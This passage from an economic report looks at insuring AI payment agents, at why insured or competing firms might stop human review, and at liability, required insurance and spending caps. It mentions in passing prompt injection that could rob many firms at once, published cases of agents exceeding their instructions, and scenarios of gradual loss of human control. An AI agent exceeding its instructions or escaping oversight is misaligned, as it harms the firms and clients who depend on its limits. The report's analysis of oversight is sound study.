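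The example also shows how rough the numbers are. By the model's logic, an agent that has only read files cannot have caused a loss, yet the default settings give its task a 4.7% chance of one. In the worked example, a $10,000 payment has about a 0.7% chance of being a mistake or a theft. An insurer would have to recalibrate the model with real payment data before using it.

Xu and colleagues tested the review rule on 1,000 real logs from coding agents. It sent 18.8% of tasks to review and left an average loss of about $3,100 in the worst 5% of cases. A panel of AI models achieved the same loss but sent 51.3% of tasks to review. A simpler rule that flagged every deletion, database change and financial action sent 25.7% to review and left a loss of about $5,000 by the same measure, so comparing amounts of money worked better than listing dangerous types of action. But the test favored the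 review rule, which used much the same formulas that set the losses.

The paper then estimated how many uses of an agent would be worth insuring, meaning the customer's benefit exceeds the combined cost of the expected claim, the tail charge, administration and any review. The results depend on the insurer's cost of carrying tail risk.

| Data | Charge for tail risk (λ) | Worth insuring without review | Worth insuring with review |
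|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers | 0 | 100% | 91.6% |
| Simulated customers | 1.0 | 51.5% | 67.5% |
| Real coding logs | 0 | 100% | 98.4% |
| Real coding logs | 1.0 | 83.6% | 83.9% |

When tail risk carried no charge, review lowered the share because it cost more than it saved for some customers. Those customers would have skipped review if given the choice, so the drop measures the cost of requiring it for everyone. At a high charge, the gain was large only among simulated customers; on the real logs it was 0.3 percentage points.

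A charge of zero is also unrealistic, because an insurer that ignores tail risk may not survive. In the paper's simulations, premiums alone, without outside capital, covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of periods when λ was 0.3 and in 79.8% when it was 1.0. An ARS-style premium covered these costs in at most 4.5% of periods. Higher premiums drove some customers away.

These results are more useful for showing how the method works than for estimating what a firm would pay. AI agents have no record of settled claims, so the paper sets its losses by scenario, using public incidents as a guide to their scale. Reviewers accepted 295 of 300 labels from the model unchanged, which supports the reasoning behind the labels but not the dollar amounts. The real logs come from coding agents, and the paper assigned only 41 of the 1,000 to a customer in finance. It also assumes that a review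 costs between $20 and $220, depending on the customer. At $220, reviewing the example firm's $10,000 payments would cost eleven times what it saves.

The method also needs an agent with a fixed job. Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can't price a general-purpose agent from its history, because its past tasks may have little in common with its next one. An agent that only pays invoices, from one account and with a known set of tools, would be easier to insure. If a firm gives one agent access to email, purchasing and payments, insurers may be unable to estimate the risk.

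### Why an insured firm might stop reviewing

Suppose the example firm buys a policy that covers both mistakes and theft, with a $500 deductible on each claim. Reviewing a $10,000 payment now saves the firm 0.5% × 50% × $500, or $1.25, by stopping mistakes, and another 50 cents by stopping thefts. The review still costs $2, more than the $1.75 it saves, so the firm saves money by no longer reviewing these payments. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss.

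Without insurance, the same review prevented $20 of losses. It still does, but most of the benefit now goes to the insurer.

| Monthly effect of reviewing 100 payments of $10,000 | Firm without insurance | Insured firm | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | $2,000 | $175 | $1,825 |
| Cost of reviews | $200 | $200 | $0 |
| Net gain | $1,800 | −$25 | $1,825 |

The firm bears the cost of not reviewing payments. An insurer that can't tell whether the firm reviews them has to assume it doesn't, and charge at least $3,650 a month to cover the expected claims on large payments. At that premium, the firm would pay $4,000 a month, including $350 in expected deductibles. If the insurer could verify the reviews, it could charge $1,825, and the firm would pay $2,200, including $175 in expected deductibles and $200 for reviews. Any discount between $25 and $1,825 a month off the $3,650 premium,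 given for verified reviews, would leave both the firm and the insurer better off than no review.

The small payments don't raise this problem. A mistake on a $100 payment costs the firm $40 on average, far below the deductible, so the firm bears the whole loss and has the same reason as before to use an automated check.

A higher deductible could also restore the firm's reason to review payments. A deductible above about $570 would be enough if the reviewer stops half of the bad payments, but it would have to be about $1,680 if the reviewer stops only 17%, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session. The insurer could instead make the firm pay a fixed percentage of each loss. The firm would still gain from reviewing at the 20% share considered earlier.

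Xu and colleagues warn that insured users may give their agents riskier work. A percentage also addresses this problem, which a fixed deductible makes worse. If the example firm raised its agent's limit from $10,000 to $100,000, a theft could cost the insurer $99,500 instead of $9,500, while the firm would still pay $500. The firm would therefore have little reason to keep the limit low unless the premium rose with it or the policy set a maximum.

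Requiring a control as a condition of cover can work better than either kind of cost sharing. Phoning suppliers about new bank details costs the example firm $100 a month and prevents $1,600 of theft. With a $500 deductible, the calls save the firm only $80, so it would stop making them. But if stopping meant losing its theft cover, the firm would give up insurance worth an average of $1,900 a month to save $100.

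That works for phone calls because an insurer can ask for a record of the call, the number and the person who answered. Human approval is harder to verify, since a log shows that someone clicked "approve" but not whether they read the invoice. If the insurer gave a discount for a reviewer who stops half of the bad payments, but the reviewer stopped 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did overall, its claims would be about $1,330 a month higher than expected. The insurer could ask the firm to plant false invoices among the agent's requests, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and base the discount on how many the reviewer stops.

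An insurer that measured results in this way might not favour human approval. If an automated check stopped 89% of bad payments, as Anthropic's check did with dangerous commands, expected claims on the large payments would fall from $3,650 to about $400 a month. If a human reviewer stopped half, they would fall only to $1,825. The insurer would have good reason to give its largest discount to firms that use the check, and little reason to add a discount for human review.

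## Judge whether private incentives would keep limits in place

Insurance can lead a firm to stop reviewing payments because the insurer bears most of the loss. Competition might have the same effect if firms that review payments have higher costs than rivals that don't. Whether it does depends on how large the extra cost is and who bears the losses that review prevents.

### The argument that cautious firms lose

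*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) presents an early version of the argument through a speculative story. Companies begin by checking an AI's work carefully. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, they remove the checks to save money. They then give the AI broader tasks, such as planning a marketing campaign, and may let it use bank accounts and hire staff to carry them out. Companies that resist these changes lose out to competitors that adopt them.

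In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why resisting pressure to remove human oversight would be expensive. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investments and supply chains, so firms that insist on strict human oversight could fall too far behind to compete. Governments also tax and regulate human work much more heavily than AI. A firm that employs someone to approve payments must pay at least the minimum wage and social security contributions, which it would not owe for an automated check.

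*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters less for payments than for forecasts about the whole economy, because agents can already pay invoices and firms already have to decide whether to approve them.

Dropping checks after a clean record makes sense for some payments. In the worked example, less than a day's record was enough to justify this for the $100 payments, while the $10,000 ones needed years. The claim that companies lose out if they resist dropping checks is harder to defend, because a firm that drops a worthwhile review becomes poorer on average. Anyone making that claim has to explain why firms would drop reviews that are worth having.

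### When a firm gains by not checking

Three economists, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer an explanation. They give every task two costs, the cost of having an AI do it and the cost of having a person check the result. A firm hands a task to an AI when the AI costs less than the wage it would pay a person. It pays for a check only when the check costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on checking that task. Firms therefore use unchecked AI when

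c_A < w and c_H ≥ B

where c_A is the cost of automating the task, w is the wage, c_H is the cost of checking and B is the verification budget. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that meet both conditions the "Runaway Risk Zone".

In the simplest version of their model, the two costs are

c_A = i / K and c_H = w × t / S

Here i ranks tasks from 0 (easiest to automate) to 1 (hardest), and K is the available computing power and knowledge. The share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people is w × K, up to a maximum of 1, so doubling K doubles that share until it reaches the maximum. Extra computing power does not change the cost of human checking. That cost falls only if the time before an error comes to light, t, gets shorter or the checkers' experience, S, grows. Experience may shrink if agents take over the routine work on which junior staff learn.

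In the break-even condition, B is p × k × L, where L counts only the part of the loss that the firm bears. For a $100 payment in the worked example, B is 10 cents and a review costs $2, so the payment is in the Runaway Risk Zone. The name exaggerates the danger, because the expected loss is 20 cents, the firm bears all of it, and a review would cost more than it saves.

For a $10,000 payment, counting both mistakes and theft, B is $20 and the firm should review it. If the firm bore only 5% of the loss, B would fall to $1 and the payment would enter the zone, although the total loss would be the same. This case should worry other people. Catalini and colleagues describe such a firm as betting that a failure will cost it less than checking would, and leaving the rest of the risk to everyone else.

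They also sketch how a firm would set its budget. It chooses B to minimise

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × N

where C(B) is spending on checks, ℓ is what the firm pays for each unit of unchecked harm, τ is how closely agents follow people's intentions (1 is perfect), s is the share of the agents' work that people can verify, which rises with B, and N is the amount of work the agents do. The best budget rises with ℓ. If ℓ is zero, the firm spends as little as it can.

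The best budget also rises with N, because a firm whose agents do more work has more to lose from leaving it unchecked. This weakens the claim that growth in agents' payments will make checking unaffordable, since more payments raise the total cost of reviews without reducing what each review saves.

Catalini and colleagues are pessimistic about using AI to check AI, since both may have the same blind spots. They model this as a penalty, which they assume is much larger than one but do not estimate. In Anthropic's tests, an automated check stopped far more dangerous coding commands than people did, which is evidence against this pessimism, at least for coding. If software can check payments about as well, extra computing power lowers the cost of checking too, and firms have less reason to leave payments unchecked. Shared blind spots would remain a danger, as they were in Project Vend.

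### A firm with too little to lose

Suppose the example firm starts paying other companies' bills as well as its own. Its agent now controls an account holding $5 million of clients' money, and thieves have a 2% chance each year of emptying it. Reviewing large transfers would halve that chance and cost $20,000 a year. The firm has $1 million of its own.

Review costs $20,000 a year and prevents an average annual loss of $50,000, so the firm and its clients together gain $30,000. But the firm can lose only its own $1 million before it goes bankrupt, and the clients bear the other $4 million. Review therefore saves the firm an average of only 1% of $1 million, or $10,000 a year. If the firm skips review, it gains an average of $10,000 a year and its clients lose $40,000. It would pay for review only if it had more than $2 million to lose.

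Legal scholars call a firm like this judgment-proof, meaning it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it might cause. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists this among several reasons firms take too little care. Others include managers' interest in short-term profits, overconfidence and the hope of a government bailout.

Skipping review also looks more profitable than it is. A firm that skips it has an 82% chance of going ten years without a theft, and in each of those years it reports $20,000 more profit than a similar firm that reviews. If the reviewing firm earns $200,000 a year, rivals see the other earning 10% more, and the only visible reason is that it doesn't review.

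Those ten years are weak evidence that the firm is safe. Suppose an investor thinks the yearly chance of a theft is either 2% or 0.1%, and considers the two equally likely. After ten years without a theft, the investor should still think there is about a 45% chance that the 2% rate is the true one.

### Whether careless firms would take over

Competition will push out cautious firms only if caution costs a lot compared with their profits. Suppose the example firm, before it takes on clients, sells $30 million of goods a year and earns a 5% profit, or $1.5 million. Reviewing every payment would cost $240,000 a year, or 16% of its profit, and a rival that reviewed nothing could use that saving to cut prices. Reviewing only the $10,000 payments costs $2,400 a year, or $8,400 if each delayed payment costs another $5. That is less than 0.6% of profit. A rival could hardly win customers with so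 small a saving, and it would lose more to theft and mistakes.

The advantage matters more for small firms that have low profits and hold other people's money, such as the bill-paying firm. Bankruptcy removes some of those that skip review, but slowly. If 50 such firms review and 50 don't, on average one that skips review fails each year, and one that reviews fails every two years. If just one reviewing firm in 200 copies its more profitable rivals each year, that cancels out the difference. If more do, skipping review spreads, even though it is riskier. Bankruptcy would be a much stronger check if thefts were common. With a 20% chance of theft each year, most firms that skip review would fail within four years.

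Catalini and colleagues give two examples of businesses that looked successful while hidden risk built up. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management did very well on every available measure until it collapsed. The property company Zillow used a pricing model that systematically overvalued the houses it bought, and its house-buying business failed in 2021. Both examples show that good results can hide a large risk, but neither business failed because it stopped asking people to approve payments.

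There is little evidence on whether firms restore human approval after a loss. The cases described earlier don't provide any, since Bankr restored an automated block, Starbucks dropped a tool that did not spend money, and brokers kept trading without approval of each order after Knight Capital's loss. No firm appears to have publicly described restoring human approval of an agent's payments after losing money, but some may have done so, because firms have little reason to advertise such a loss.

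Customers can also reward caution. Suppose the bill-paying firm has 100 clients with $50,000 each in the account. If thieves empty it, each client still loses $40,000 after the firm pays out everything it has. Review saves each client an average of $400 a year and costs the firm $200 per client. Clients would therefore gain even if a careful firm charged them $200 more to cover that cost, so the firm could keep their business without losing money.

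This works only if clients can tell which firms review. If they can't, the firm that skips review charges $200 less and wins their business. Catalini and colleagues expect such a market to fill with cheap, unchecked work unless sellers can prove their quality, which they argue makes checking a competitive advantage. Firms with good records of past failures and enough capital could sell guarantees on their agents' work. They expect these guarantees first in finance and healthcare, where regulators already penalise errors.

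Their example is ElevenLabs, which launched an insured AI voice agent in February 2026. The company earned a certificate from AIUC, the insurer and certifier described earlier, after a process that included simulated attacks, and outside insurers could then cover the agent's failures. ElevenLabs evidently expected customers to value this, but the launch alone doesn't show how many paid more for it. The certificate also covers only tests of the agent, not a person's approval of what it does for each customer.

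MIT Sloan, the business school where Catalini works, published an article on the research. The article recommends a middle course of monitoring AI systems' output and bringing people back in when needed, which resembles the policy of reviewing only large or unusual payments.

### What a firm's own interest leaves unprotected

A firm has good reason to protect its own money. The example firm gains by reviewing its $10,000 payments if its reviewer is attentive, so no law has to require the review. A firm has much less reason to prevent losses that fall on other people.

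Some of those losses fall on clients, as above, or on the small merchants who absorb disputes over an agent's bad purchases. Other losses are harder to trace. The Oregon city government recovered its $6 million partly because someone else's theft had prompted a warning. Whoever exposes a fraud protects later victims but earns nothing for it. Catalini and colleagues note more generally that one firm's checking produces knowledge and tools that help other firms. A firm that bears only a fraction of the total harm spends too little on checks.

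Review can also harm outsiders, because thieves may move to other firms if it only makes one firm harder to rob than others. If it instead makes false invoices unprofitable, thieves may give up, and everyone benefits. The firm gets the same benefit either way, so it cannot tell from its own accounts which has happened.

Failures that hit many firms at once are a separate problem. If thousands of firms use the same model, one newly discovered prompt injection could let thieves rob many of them in the same week. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* shows why an insurer cannot make this risk disappear by covering more firms. As the number of insured firms grows, the variance of the average loss per firm approaches

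q(1 − q)(S − I)²

where q is the chance of a shared failure, S is the average loss per firm when one happens and I is the average loss otherwise. Ordinary losses average out across firms, but this term does not depend on how many firms there are.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms that each lose $48,000 in an ordinary year, which is what the example firm loses on its large payments without review. Suppose also that each year has a 1% chance that a flaw in a shared model lets thieves take $500,000 from every firm. The insurer pays $48 million in an ordinary year and $500 million in a bad one. By the formula, the standard deviation is about $45,000 per firm, which is nearly as much as the ordinary loss, and adding more firms doesn't reduce it.

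Each firm would count this risk as an average cost of $5,000 a year and leave out the harm to suppliers whose customers all lost their money at once. Firms could reduce the shared risk by checking payments with a different model from the one that makes them, as Catalini and colleagues recommend for high-stakes work, but part of the benefit would again go to others.

A third kind of harm can occur without any bad payments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy serves people's needs partly because it depends on them as workers and buyers. US consumers account for about 70% of national spending, and workers receive about 60% of national income. If AI systems do most of the work and decide what firms buy and invest in, markets could gradually stop responding to what people want, even while output grows.

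The break-even condition leaves out this harm, which could occur even if every payment went to the right supplier at a fair price and there were no loss for an insurer to cover or a court to compensate. In the worked example, a person approves 1% of the payments but about half of the money. If an automated check became good enough to replace the reviewer, people would no longer approve any of the money, and the change would make financial sense for the firm.

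It is less clear that approving payments would keep people in control. A firm's owners still set its agent's budget, keep the profits and can switch the agent off. An employee who approves nearly everything without reading it adds little to that control. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly worried about a later stage, when AI has replaced most paid work and runs systems too fast or complex for people to follow. Limits on what agents may own, and the power to withdraw their authority, seem more relevant to that concern than having a person approve each invoice.

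### Liability, required insurance and mandatory limits

Whether the bill-paying firm skips review depends on what the law requires. In the table below, premiums equal the average claim, with no margin for the insurer, and insurance covers the whole $5 million. The last column gives the clients' average loss if the firm takes the cheaper option open to it.

| Rule | Firm's yearly cost if it skips review | Firm's yearly cost if it reviews | Clients' average yearly loss |
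|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $20,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Liability for the whole loss | $20,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Required insurance, and the insurer can verify review | $100,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| Required insurance, and the insurer cannot verify review | $100,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
| Required review | Not allowed | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| $1 million cap on the money the agent controls | $20,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

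**Liability** works when the firm can pay and the victim can prove what happened. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that negligence law already requires firms to limit an agent's authority and be able to revoke it. Because published cases show agents exceeding their instructions, a firm could not claim that this kind of harm was unforeseeable. If courts agree, firms with enough assets will have a strong reason to set limits without any new law. But the argument supports spending caps and an off switch more clearly than approval of every payment.

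Liability also has drawbacks. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that trade over blockchains, warns that people who are fully liable for an agent will control it so tightly that it cannot do much. Liability is partly meant to produce tight control, but a firm that fears lawsuits may also review payments that are not worth reviewing. The proposal suggests moving gradually to insurance and to collateral that agents post against the damage they might do. Collateral is expensive for a small firm. The bill-paying firm would need to put up another $1 million before review became worth its cost. If capital costs 8% a year, that would cost $80,000, compared with $70,000 for insurance and review together.

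**Required insurance** makes the firm pay for losses it could not cover itself. In the table, it leads the firm to review only if the insurer can verify the reviews and lower the premium for them. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for agents, warns that insurance risks moral hazard unless liability depends on whether firms check that their agents stay within set limits.

Insurers may not be ready to do this well. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Insurers that overestimate their customers' care will charge careless firms too little. Charging everyone the same premium can also reward risk. In simulations in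 *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, pricing by product alone made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and gave some financial users a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000.

Requiring insurance also raises costs for small firms. The bill-paying firm's average cost would rise from $20,000 to $70,000 a year, and the increase would take a quarter of its $200,000 profit. Some firms would stop handling clients' money, which would reduce competition. But each remaining firm's clients would gain $80,000 a year, more than the firm's extra $50,000 cost.

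Trout concludes that required insurance does the most good for rare catastrophes and the least for ordinary losses, which firms already have reason to prevent. For developers of the most advanced AI, Trout proposes a narrow requirement and a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the companies it covers. A company could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, because the company would still bear the risk. This approach may not suit payments, because an insurer shared by a few large developers can watch them closely but could not give the same attention to thousands of firms with payment agents. Trout works for AIUC, though AIUC did not fund the research.

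Neither liability nor ordinary insurance deals well with failures shared by many firms. A government could promise to cover the worst losses, but firms and insurers that expect a bailout have less reason to prevent them. The government could reduce this problem by charging for the coverage in advance and making spending caps a condition of it.

**Mandatory limits** do not depend on anyone estimating a loss correctly. Under a $1 million cap, the bill-paying firm still skips review, but that is now the right choice. A thief can take at most $1 million, which the firm can repay. Review would prevent half of those thefts, which is worth $10,000 a year to everyone together, less than the $20,000 that review costs. The table leaves out the cost of the cap. The firm would have to bring in clients' money in smaller amounts and might pay some bills late. If the smaller transfers and late payments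 cost less than $50,000 a year, the cap would still be cheaper than insurance with verified review.

A law requiring human approval would be much blunter. If it made the example firm review its 9,900 small payments as well as the large ones, the extra reviews would cost twenty times as much as the losses they prevented. The law also could not ensure that anyone reads the requests. In the bill-paying example, a reviewer who approved everything would leave the clients' average loss at $80,000 instead of cutting it to $40,000.

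Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, among other measures, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it, for example by splitting a large payment into small ones. Countries that reject the rule could also gain an economic advantage over those that adopt it. These risks are greatest for expensive rules, such as requiring approval of every payment, and small for spending caps, which cost little until an agent reaches them.

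Catalini and colleagues think that governments cannot slow automation and should instead make firms pay for the harm they cause. They would first require standard incident reports and records that outsiders can audit, because insurers cannot otherwise price the risk. They would then require financial guarantees for agents above a certain level of autonomy, in proportion to the harm those agents could do. They concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the wider effects of very advanced AI.

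Making firms pay for harm would not address people's loss of control over resources, because no one can sue or file a claim over a payment that went as planned. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments start by measuring this loss, partly through the scale of unsupervised AI spending. A firm could compile the spending figure from its payment records at little cost. The example firm would report $990,000 a month now, and $1.99 million if it replaced its reviewer with software.
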